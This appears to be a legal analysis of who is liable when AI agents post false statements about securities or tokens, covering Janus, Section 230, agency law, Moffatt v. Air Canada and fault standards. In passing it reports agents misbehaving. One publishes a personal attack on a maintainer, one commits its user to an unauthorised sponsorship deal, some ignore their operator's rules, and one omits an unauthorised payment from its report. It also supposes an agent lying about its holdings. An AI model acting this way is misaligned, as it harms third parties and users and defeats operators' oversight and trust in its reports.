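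Even an emoji may count as a misleading statement. *Beyond Issuers* (Mitts, 2025) describes a suit against Ryan Cohen, an investor in the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. Cohen responded to a negative CNBC article about the company with a tweet containing a smiling moon emoji, and the share price rose sharply. He then sold his whole stake for a profit of $68 million. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that the emoji was misleading because followers took it as a call to buy. Mitts, who discloses paid work on one or more of the matters he discusses, sees the case as part of a growing focus on people who post about companies they don't run. An operator who adds the same emoji to her agent's false claim has arguably made a misleading statement herself.

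Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, anyone who controls a person liable for a violation is also liable, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. An operator may control her agent, but the section requires a liable *person*, and software isn't one. If the operator is not the maker and nobody else has committed a violation, section 20(a) does not make her liable. Section 20(b), which bans violating the law "through or by means of" another person, has the same limitation.

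Section 20(a) is more useful when a company or foundation operates the agent. If the foundation that Ayrey announced for Truth Terminal made a fraudulent statement about a security, investors could also sue whoever controlled the foundation. That person would want to show good faith, and records of regular checks on the agent would help. This creates a reason to supervise the agent, which partly offsets the incentive that *Janus* creates.

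Aiding and abetting means knowingly or recklessly giving substantial help to someone else's violation. The SEC can pursue it under section 20(e), but private investors cannot. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2009 and 2010 to let investors sue, according to the Congressional Research Service, but investors still had no such right in 2019. A programmer who helps an agent deceive people has aided a violation only if the operator or another person committed one.

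The SEC can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities and does not contain the word "make". One part bans obtaining money or property "by means of" an untrue statement, which fits an operator who sells shares to people who believed her agent's false post. Langevoort calls section 17(a) the most direct way for the SEC to avoid *Janus*, though at least one trial court has applied *Janus* to it. He also argues that *Janus* should limit only private suits. But the appeals court in *Lorenzo* applied the maker test to an SEC case, and the Supreme Court assumed that it was right to do so.

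### Four kinds of agent

The table below assumes that an agent falsely denies holding a security. Each entry gives the most likely target, who would be liable only if they also had the required state of mind.

| Arrangement | Maker | Scheme | Adoption | Section 20(a) | Aiding and abetting (SEC only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's branded agent | The firm | The firm, or staff who knowingly spread the post | The firm, though rarely needed | Whoever controls the firm, unless they acted in good faith | Staff or contractors who helped the firm's fraud |
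| A hobbyist's agent | Probably the hobbyist | The hobbyist, if they planned the deception | The hobbyist, if they endorse the post | Nobody | Anyone who helped the hobbyist's fraud |
| An agent whose operator also holds the token | Probably the operator | The operator, especially if they sell after the post | The operator, if they endorse the post | Nobody, unless the operator is a company | Partners who helped the operator's fraud |
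| An agent steered by outsiders' prompts | Usually the operator; possibly an outsider who dictates the post | The outsider, if they planned the deception | The operator, if they endorse the post | Nobody, unless a company is liable | Outsiders who helped an operator's fraud |

The firm is the easiest defendant because its name is on the account. It may also be liable for its employees under the agency law doctrines of apparent authority and vicarious liability.

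Owning the asset an agent posts about doesn't change who made the statement, but it does give the operator a motive, and a sale soon after the post would be good evidence of a scheme. In that case, investors might not need to prove that the operator made the post. A hobbyist who owns none of the asset and never reads the posts is harder to sue, because the case may depend on who made the statement and scienter will be difficult to prove.

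Prompts from outsiders are the hardest to classify. A user who asks leading questions is like a speechwriter, because the agent may answer differently or not at all. But if a user tricks the agent into publishing an exact sentence, the user has controlled both what was said and whether it was posted. In *Janus*, Justice Thomas noted that nobody had alleged the management company filed the prospectuses itself and falsely attributed them to the trust. That suggests an impostor could be the maker, although the Court didn't decide the question.

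The case of the buyer who made money on $RUSSELL after Truth Terminal mentioned "Russell" would be a poor test of this. The bot had asked an odd question, which is hard to call a false statement. Even if the buyer had prompted the bot to ask it, investors would have to prove that there was a deceptive scheme and that the token was a security.

### The developer of the model

A model company produces an agent's words in a way that an ordinary supplier does not. In *Janus*, the government argued that "make" should mean "create", which would have brought developers much closer to liability, but the Court rejected that definition. A developer like Meta doesn't decide whether a particular agent posts a particular sentence, so it looks even less like a maker than a speechwriter does. It also usually doesn't know what assets the agent holds, which makes a scheme or aiding claim difficult.

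Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GZERO Media that liability generally falls on whoever deploys a model (*Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*). The deployer may have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model, depending partly on how much the deployer changed it. Ayrey trained Llama further, which would weaken any attempt to shift liability to Meta.

Developers aren't treating the question as settled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its initial public offering, in which the company warned of claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". The warning is weak evidence that such claims would succeed, since companies list many risks in these documents to protect themselves, and it covers many kinds of harm besides securities fraud. A developer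 that runs its own posting agent is also an operator, so the usual reasons for thinking it isn't the maker no longer apply.

### When a website's own AI writes the text

Websites have a separate defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". X can therefore usually rely on it when sued over a post by a user's agent. The defence is weaker when the site's own software writes the text. Lawfare gives the example of people asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post on X is true. X then both distributes the original post and generates the answer.

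According to the magazine Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said the law is no defence for content that ChatGPT creates. The magazine also raises the possibility that a chatbot could count as a separate content provider, which might leave the site immune and the chatbot impossible to sue. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, warned that immunity for AI-written libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The separate-provider theory also fits the statute poorly, because the statute defines a content provider as a "person or entity" and software is legally neither.

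Recent rulings mostly favour Cox's view, but they come from early stages of litigation. In March 2026, a court denied Meta the Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write advertisements. In *Suddeth*, decided the same month, a court accepted the defence because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified content. Goldman (2026) discusses both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The difference suggests that a site takes a greater legal risk by helping to write a false post about a token than by showing it to more people.

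Two defamation cases against Google involve similar facts. In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue claims that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault about him, Claims Journal (2026) reports. In the other case, LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million because a Google tool allegedly generated a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a federal court sent that case back to state court in January 2026 without deciding whether Google is liable.

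Lawyers disagree about how far courts will extend Section 230. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending it as far as possible to protect platforms. Senator Ted Cruz's objection had blocked Senator Josh Hawley's bill to deny AI companies that immunity. By July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset. Walke's prediction looks less likely than it did in 2025, though *Suddeth* fits it. If courts grow more reluctant, Polymarket would have a fairly weak Section 230 defence for its AI-written timelines.

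Section 230 can also protect users who pass on other people's material, so an operator might invoke it after reposting her agent's claim. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) covers *Frazier v. Chabot*, in which a court declined to hold a person who had republished an article immune as a matter of law. The court said the immunity covers someone who "merely passively permits" publication. Goldman fairly objects that publishing is never passive. But an operator has a more basic problem, because words from an agent she set up and instructed may not come from "another" provider.

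Investors who get past Section 230 may still have their claims dismissed, as happened in *Bouck* in June 2026, when the court held that federal securities law preempted them. Such investors may have to rely on Rule 10b-5. *Janus* would then be a serious obstacle if an advertiser had the final say over an ad that Meta's AI helped to write. It would be less of an obstacle against a site that generates and publishes its own market commentary, since no outside advertiser has the final say over that commentary.

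## What agency law says when the agent is software

Someone who loses money on a memecoin because of a false post will often have to sue under state law, for fraud or negligent misrepresentation. The narrow definition of a maker in *Janus* does not govern those claims. State courts can turn to agency law, which has detailed rules on when one person is liable for what another says. But judges developed those rules for people, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to software.

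### When a principal answers for a person's words

Suppose a fund hires a press officer to post about its trades, and she writes that the fund holds no shares in a company when it holds thousands. The fund is the principal and she is its legal agent. The fund could be liable to readers on several grounds under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow.

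If her boss told her to deny the holding, she had actual authority, meaning she reasonably believed, from what the fund told her, that it wanted her to do this. If she is an employee and misread a spreadsheet, the fund is still liable for her carelessness because she made the mistake while doing her job. An employer avoids this kind of liability when the employee was pursuing a purpose entirely her own, which judges call a frolic.

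Section 7.08 of the Restatement covers apparent authority. Suppose the fund had given her a title and the password to its official account, but had privately told her never to discuss its holdings. Readers can't see that instruction. If the fund's own conduct led them to reasonably believe she spoke for it, the fund is liable for her misrepresentation, even if she lied for her own benefit.

The Supreme Court applied this idea to a damaging letter in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). The society publishes safety codes for boilers, and volunteers from industry interpret them. Hydrolevel had won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for a boiler safety device. A McDonnell & Miller vice president who served on the society's boiler subcommittee met its chairman, along with colleagues from the company. McDonnell & Miller then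 sent the society a question about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman prepared a reply that in effect called Hydrolevel's product unsafe. The reply went out on the society's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the product.

The Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although the men had acted for a competitor of Hydrolevel, not the society. It reasoned that a statement made with apparent authority carries the weight of the principal's reputation. It also refused to limit liability to statements the society had approved, because that would encourage the society to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. Such a limit would likewise encourage operators to let AI agents post without reading what they write, so the reasoning fits AI agents well, although the case concerned competition, not investors.

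In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who drafted the Restatement, uses internet cases to show the limits of apparent authority. In one, Albert Arillotta bought old railcars by email and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, a company that had given Arillotta an email address at its domain. The court ruled for Recovery Express because an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to commit it to a large purchase. An AI agent's own claim to speak for a fund would likewise prove little. Apparent authority would require some act by the fund itself, such as linking to the agent's account from its website.

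Giving money to a speaker doesn't make the donor a principal. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a woman sued over a message that falsely accused her of owning looted paintings. The website that carried it had received $8,000 from a commercial sponsor. The court held that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions because it had no right to control what the site published. Marc Andreessen would have a similar defence if sued over Truth Terminal's posts, since he described his $50,000 as an unconditional grant.

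### Tool or stand-in for a person

If the fund replaces its press officer with an AI agent, the AI is not the fund's legal agent, because agency arises only when two persons agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. In a textbook, Kleinberger (2011) writes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent". A comment in the Restatement likewise treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. DeMott compares them to typewriters, calculators and fax machines. She writes that if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

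DeMott was writing in 2006, and AI agents, unlike typewriters, can compose sentences. Dalton Powell, who has written on legal personhood for AI, expects truly autonomous systems to test the Restatement's view. But no later edition has replaced it, and a court that follows it will treat an AI agent's post as the operator's own words.

A court could instead reason by analogy, asking whether the operator would have been liable if a person in the AI agent's position had written the post. It would hold the operator to whatever authority she appeared to give the agent. The two approaches often, but not always, lead to the same result.

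| What happened | If the agent is a tool | If courts reason by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks a private instruction not to discuss its holdings | The operator's statement | The operator's statement if her conduct led readers reasonably to think the agent spoke for her |
| The profile warns that the operator does not stand behind the posts | The operator's statement, though readers may be unreasonable to rely on it | Probably not the operator's |
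| Readers think the agent is independent and know of no operator | The operator's statement | The operator's only if she actually authorised it, or the court treats the agent like an employee |
| An outsider persuades the agent to post a falsehood | Probably the operator's statement | The operator's if the agent appeared to have her authority |
| A thief posts with a stolen password | Not the operator's | Not the operator's, unless she made the thief look authorised |

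An operator isn't liable for every mistake in her agent's statements, even when they count as her own. If the law treats the agent as a tool, a reader suing for negligent misrepresentation must show that the operator herself was careless, for instance because she never compared the agent's notes with its wallet. If the law instead treats it like a human agent, she could be liable without being at fault, but only if the software had committed the kind of wrong that a person can commit, and it is hard to say what deceit, for example, would mean for software.

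Private instructions to an agent rarely protect the operator from liability, even when agency law applies only by analogy. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott also discusses, a record company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with its recordings. The company had told its legal agent to promise the singers payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised them unconditional payment. The court held the company to his promise because nobody in the music business had heard of the restriction and the singers had no reason to suspect it. Similarly, when an AI agent regularly posts about its trades, its followers have no reason to suspect that its operator has banned it from discussing its holdings.

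Hidden operators do much better if courts treat software like a human agent. Many of GOAT's buyers believed that an AI had acted by itself, so they didn't think it spoke for an operator. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that when a human agent makes a contract without revealing her principal, the other side can hold her to it personally. That liability gives her a reason to say whom she works for, but it can't motivate software, which has nothing to lose. Courts that relied only on apparent authority would therefore reward operators for staying hidden. This is probably the best practical argument for treating the agent as a tool.

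The approaches also differ when an agent strays far from its task. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares an agent that changes its own goals without consulting anyone to an employee on a frolic. DeMott rejects that comparison because a malfunctioning program has no purposes of its own, so its user can't disclaim responsibility as an employer can for a driver who goes off on personal business. In one of Yao's examples, from February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an agent, apparently built on OpenClaw, and the agent published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and blog, and had not read the post beforehand. Blogging was therefore within the agent's assigned work, even though retaliating against the maintainer had nothing to do with fixing bugs.

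If a court called that a frolic, the operator might not be liable, and Yao would then look to strict product liability, which holds makers of defective products liable without proof of fault. This is a poor substitute for an investor because US product liability generally covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. DeMott's position is better here because an operator who gives an agent a public account and no reviewer has chosen to accept some unpredictability, and readers had no say in that choice.

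Outsiders who persuade an agent to promote their token resemble the boiler company in *Hydrolevel*, which got a competitor's product condemned in a letter on an engineering society's stationery. The society was liable because it had let its subcommittee act with the society's reputation behind it. If a trader coaxed a firm's branded agent into falsely denying that it held a token, the firm would struggle to argue that only the trader was responsible. GOAT is a weaker example, because "I endorse" is hard to call a false statement of fact.

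A company that supplies an AI system can also be a legal agent, since a company is a person in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a California federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The case is about discrimination, and this early ruling doesn't settle it. But if a fund pays a company to run an AI agent that posts for the fund, investors could argue that the company is the fund's legal agent without addressing the software's legal status.

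### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement concerns an airline ticket. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but offered only a C$200 coupon.

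In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That would be wrong in law even for human employees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

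That is the tool approach, and Rivers still required fault. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. The second finding could help people misled by an agent whose wallet is public. A link in the chatbot's own answer didn't defeat Moffatt's claim, so an operator would seem to have a weaker defence in arguing that readers could have found the wallet's address and looked it up themselves. But traders expect hype from strangers more than airline customers expect errors from an airline.

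The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. It made two addition errors of $10 each, both in Air Canada's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims worth up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its rulings don't bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. There was no oral hearing, and Air Canada neither explained how its chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. Steve Hedley, a legal academic in Ireland, wrote on a mailing list that the decision was low-level and its analysis superficial (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, gives it more weight as a milestone, but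 describes it as a small step from earlier cases that held people responsible for pre-programmed tools.

The decision in *Moffatt* also depended on the duty of care that Air Canada owed Moffatt because he was its customer. Most agents have no such relationship with their readers. The operator of a bot on X doesn't normally sell anything to the bot's followers, and courts are reluctant to make people pay for careless words to strangers. *Moffatt* is therefore good support for the claim that an agent's words count as its operator's, but much weaker support for the claim that the operator owes readers compensation.

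### Electronic agents and the Davos sponsorship

Contract law addressed automated dealing before the law of misrepresentation did. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". As DeMott notes, the Act's official commentary describes this agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

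UETA was written for programs that stay within preset limits. Its commentary says AI might one day let programs learn and rewrite their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to account for those abilities. An OpenClaw agent that edits its own notes already does some of this.

Yao summarises a case that raises the problem, which the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

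No court ruled on the deal, and the two approaches could easily have produced different results. If the agent was Heyneman's tool, the promise was his, as if he had sent the email himself, though he could still have argued that the organisers knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. If agency law applied by analogy, the organisers would have had to show that Heyneman did something to suggest that the agent could commit him to $31,000. Letting it send emails probably wasn't enough, for the same reason Arillotta's email address wasn't.

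Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a legal agent who has permission to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the other $50. An AI agent, unlike a human one, can't owe anything, so the loss has to fall on its user or on the other party.

These rules apply to public posts only in limited cases. UETA covers transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a post to followers is not normally a transaction. UETA could matter if an agent misstates its holdings while negotiating a sale directly with a buyer. An operator who tells an agent to post about its portfolio is also in a worse position than Heyneman, who asked for meetings and got a sponsorship. The operator gets the kind of statement they asked for, even if it turns out to be false.

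### Statutes that bar the excuse

Two states have passed laws against the argument that Air Canada seemed to make. California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025)). Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). Labour unions supported the bill, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*).

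The law removes a defence without creating a new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove every element of an existing one. As Yao notes, it doesn't settle how developers and users should divide responsibility. Because it also covers developers, it lends some support to Anthropic's warning to investors about claims over agents that its customers run. As a state law, it doesn't change what investors must prove under Rule 10b-5.

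AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. An operator who can't argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which is nearly the same defense. How much the law achieves will depend on how courts treat the foreseeability defense. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm and not the exact way it happens, so published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make further ones foreseeable. That argument is persuasive for false posts about holdings, since Lobstar Wilde has already publicly misjudged its own wallet.

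Utah's rule fits false statements more closely. Those accused of violating the state's consumer-protection statutes cannot argue in their defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", committed the violation or was used in it (Utah Legislature's *Utah Code*). The rule covers only statutes that the state's consumer-protection division enforces, and a separate division enforces Utah's securities law. The legislature also passed a bill in 2026 to bar a similar defence in libel and slander cases (Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256*).

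Under a 2024 Utah criminal statute, a person can be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it (Counsel Stack's *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024)). "Otherwise causes" could cover an operator who steers the agent into telling a lie without asking for one, but it would not cover an operator who didn't intend the agent to lie.

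There is no federal equivalent. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions AI agents once. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order lists wire fraud only in connection with such break-ins, so it does not cover a false post about a token. It contains nothing on civil liability for what agents say. Its wording does treat agents as things people employ, which is consistent with the Restatement.

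### Better tools, better tort law or legal standing

Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are tools, and think agency law is most useful as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Much of their confidence comes from online shopping, where an agent can't buy a book unless the shop's software accepts the order, so the shop can demand proof of identity and payment. Readers of a post have no similar protection. X will publish an agent's claim about its wallet without proof, because X doesn't rely on the claim.

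Desai and Riedl also think software can be required to inform its user with "little room to disobey", compared with a human agent. This is too optimistic about language models. The Manifold trio stopped following their written rules, and OpenAI's research model left an unauthorised payment out of its report. Their claim is more plausible if ordinary code does the reporting, for example by copying each transaction from the blockchain to the operator without involving the model.

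In their 2025 paper, Riedl and Desai argue that developers should train agents in two duties from agency law, loyalty and disclosure. Their example of disloyalty is a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. But loyalty protects the user, not the people who read the agent's public statements, and a loyal agent might repeatedly praise its operator's tokens. The duty to disclose would help those readers more, and here it would mean telling them who the agent works for.

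Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI requires a new system of liability. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Courts, he argues, already know how to handle such cases. He is probably right about false posts, because false statements are a familiar wrong even when software writes them. One of his main refinements, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, would help investors less, since product liability rarely covers purely financial losses like theirs.

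Other scholars would give AI agents some legal standing. Samir Chopra and Laurence White concluded in 2011 that the law would need to accept personhood for agents as they grew more independent. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have since argued for AI rights on economic grounds. A Stanford group that included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's Supreme Court, considered the question for speech in Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021). The group's list of possible offences included claims that would count as manipulating financial markets. The group suggested that society might find it useful to treat an agent as an entity, like a company or a dangerous animal, once experience had made it unique enough. Owners might have to buy insurance before letting an agent speak in public. The group did not recommend this and acknowledged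 the drawbacks.

Desai and Riedl object that personhood could bring liability shields and so weaken accountability. That depends on what kind of person the agent becomes. The press officer is a person, and her employer is still liable for her posts. If an AI agent became a person but still worked for an operator, section 7.08 would apply to it directly and the operator would remain liable. The danger arises when an agent works for nobody, has its own wallet, and has a former operator who says he has let it go. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues that agency law exists to stop principals from escaping the consequences of choosing to act through others. Releasing a profitable bot into independence would be a way to escape them.

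A plaintiff who won a judgment against an independent agent could also collect only what its wallet held at the time, and an agent can give its assets away by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did. Compulsory insurance would help, but somebody would have to pay the premiums, and insurers would presumably want to know who set the agent up and who could stop it.

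## Fault when no person meant to deceive

A court may decide that an agent's false post was its operator's statement and still not hold the operator liable, because most laws against false statements also require some kind of fault. The required fault ranges from intent to deceive to none. Investors can sue under some of the laws that require more fault, but mostly only government agencies can enforce the laws that require the least.

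### The ladder of fault

In 1968 Leston Nay, president of a small Chicago brokerage, killed himself and left a note calling the firm bankrupt. For more than twenty years he had persuaded customers to invest in high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and had kept the money. The customers sued the firm's auditor, Ernst & Ernst. Nay let nobody else open his mail, even when he was away, and the customers argued that competent auditors would have discovered this rule and so exposed the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but not of dishonesty.

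In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the auditors. Rule 10b-5 rests on a statute that bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", and the Court thought those words described deliberate wrongdoing, so investors who sue under the rule must prove scienter. An operator who never compares her agent's posts with its account is careless in much the same way as the auditors allegedly were, and investors can't recover from her under Rule 10b-5 by proving only that she should have checked.

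The Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and the federal appeals courts have since generally accepted that it is. Many use a definition from *Sundstrand*, a 1977 Seventh Circuit case, which puts recklessness much closer to knowledge than to ordinary carelessness. The defendant must have departed so far from ordinary care that he created a danger of misleading investors, and the danger must have been either known to him or too obvious to miss.

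The SEC can bring some claims that are easier to prove. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act, but not under section 17(a)(2) or (3), where negligence is enough. Part (2) prohibits obtaining money through untrue statements and does not mention the speaker's state of mind. Part (3) covers practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer, and the Court read that wording as focused on the practices' effect.

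Section 17(a) applies only to sellers, so it does not cover an operator whose agent talks down a share's price to let her buy it cheaply. The Court also noted that it had never decided whether investors can sue under section 17(a), and most lower courts have since held that they can't.

The Advisers Act has a similar division. The SEC must prove scienter under section 206(1) but only negligence under sections 206(2) and (4). The Federal Trade Commission Act requires no intent, so an honest mistake can be a deceptive practice.

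| Fault required | Law | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Rule 10b-5 | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold |
| Intent or recklessness | CFTC Rule 180.1 | The CFTC, and some traders |
| Negligence | Securities Act section 17(a)(2) and (3) | The SEC |
| Negligence | Advisers Act section 206(2) and (4) | The SEC; clients can cancel their contract and recover fees, but not claim damages |
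| Negligence | Negligent misrepresentation under state law | People to whom the speaker owed a duty of care |
| Negligence, with the seller having to disprove it | Securities statutes in many states | Buyers, against whoever sold to them |
| None | FTC Act section 5 | The FTC; many states let consumers sue under similar laws of their own |

Private investors can bring some claims that require only negligence, but these rarely apply to public posts. A follower who buys on an exchange usually can't show that the operator was the seller, and operators seldom owe strangers a duty of care.

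Under Rule 10b-5, investors must also meet a demanding standard before they can see the operator's files. A 1995 statute requires their complaint to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. "The model made it up" will often be a plausible innocent explanation, because agents demonstrably make things up. Evidence that they do so also helps investors, since an operator who knows how often agents invent things has more reason to check.

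### Ignoring earlier falsehoods

The facts of *Aaron* help show when carelessness becomes something worse. Peter Aaron supervised salesmen at a New York brokerage. In 1974 and 1975, two of them told investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would have a small car on the market within six weeks. The company had no plans to make a car and was losing money. Its lawyer phoned Aaron twice and described what the salesmen were saying, and Aaron had a file on the company that contradicted their claims. He promised that the statements would stop, told one of the salesmen to call the lawyer, and did nothing more.

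The trial judge found that Aaron had intentionally failed to stop statements he knew were false, and that this amounted to scienter. When the Supreme Court sent the case back, the SEC (1980) argued that he had at least been reckless. In *Securities And Exchange Commission v. Peter E. Aaron*, the Second Circuit upheld the judgment on the basis of the trial judge's finding. Someone who says nothing false himself can therefore have scienter if he knowingly lets the people he supervises continue to deceive investors.

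Suppose a reader shows an operator that her agent denied holding shares that were in its account. If she does nothing and the agent repeats the denial the next week, her position is close to Aaron's. It may be worse, because she can stop the agent with a command, while Aaron would have had to discipline two employees.

The comparison is weaker if the second falsehood differs from the first. A salesman with a successful pitch will repeat it to the next customer, but a model may never make the same mistake twice. The three agents on Manifold got the launch dates of AI models wrong. A complaint about those dates would have warned their operator that the agents were unreliable, but it probably would not have made it obvious that they might later lie about their holdings. A court would probably consider how similar the falsehoods were and how easily the operator could have prevented the second.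 A script that checks claims about holdings against the account balance takes little work to write, so an operator who still hasn't added one after two false denials would struggle to argue that she was merely careless.

An inadequate response can also expose an operator to liability. The trio's operator wrote rules after the agents resolved markets wrongly, but the agents later stopped following them. Writing the rules was a reasonable first step, but repeating an instruction after watching an agent ignore it looks inadequate in much the same way as Aaron telling his salesman to call the lawyer.

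An operator who never reads replies to her agent's posts will not see complaints about them. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. Singapore's courts call this "Nelsonian knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye. But an operator who has lost interest in her agent isn't necessarily avoiding the truth. Unless the danger was obvious from the start, she may be less likely to be held liable than a more diligent operator who read a complaint and responded badly.

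### What an organisation knows

When a firm runs the AI agent, investors must show that the firm itself had scienter, and a firm can know things only through people. Suppose a fund's trader buys shares on Monday, and on Tuesday its press officer, who hasn't heard about the purchase, posts that the fund owns none. Under the doctrine of imputation, agency law generally treats a principal as knowing whatever its legal agents know that is material to their duties. The law would therefore treat the fund as knowing that its post is false, because the trader knows about the purchase.

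Courts are more cautious about fraud. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the particular officials who made, approved or supplied information for the statement. It would not combine one employee's innocent statement with another's knowledge. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit was somewhat more generous to plaintiffs. Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could infer that the company had scienter without naming the guilty executive, because well-informed officials would have approved such a dramatic announcement.

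Posner's inference doesn't work well for AI agents. It depends on somebody senior reading important statements before they go out, but a firm may have chosen an AI agent so that nobody has to. The agent can publish an equally dramatic falsehood without anyone at the firm seeing it first. If someone at the firm whose job is to supervise the agent knows that it is misstating its holdings, the usual rules apply.

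Courts impute knowledge to a firm from its legal agents, and software isn't one, so investors probably couldn't succeed by arguing that the AI agent itself knew. Its memory file may list the shares correctly, and its log may contain a line such as "deny the holding or the price will fall". But if the agent is a tool, these files are the firm's documents, and a firm can own a document without knowing what it says. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's own files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove that the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to belong to the people responsible for publishing it. *Sullivan* is a libel case with its own constitutional standard, but a court would probably reason similarly about a memory file that nobody had opened.

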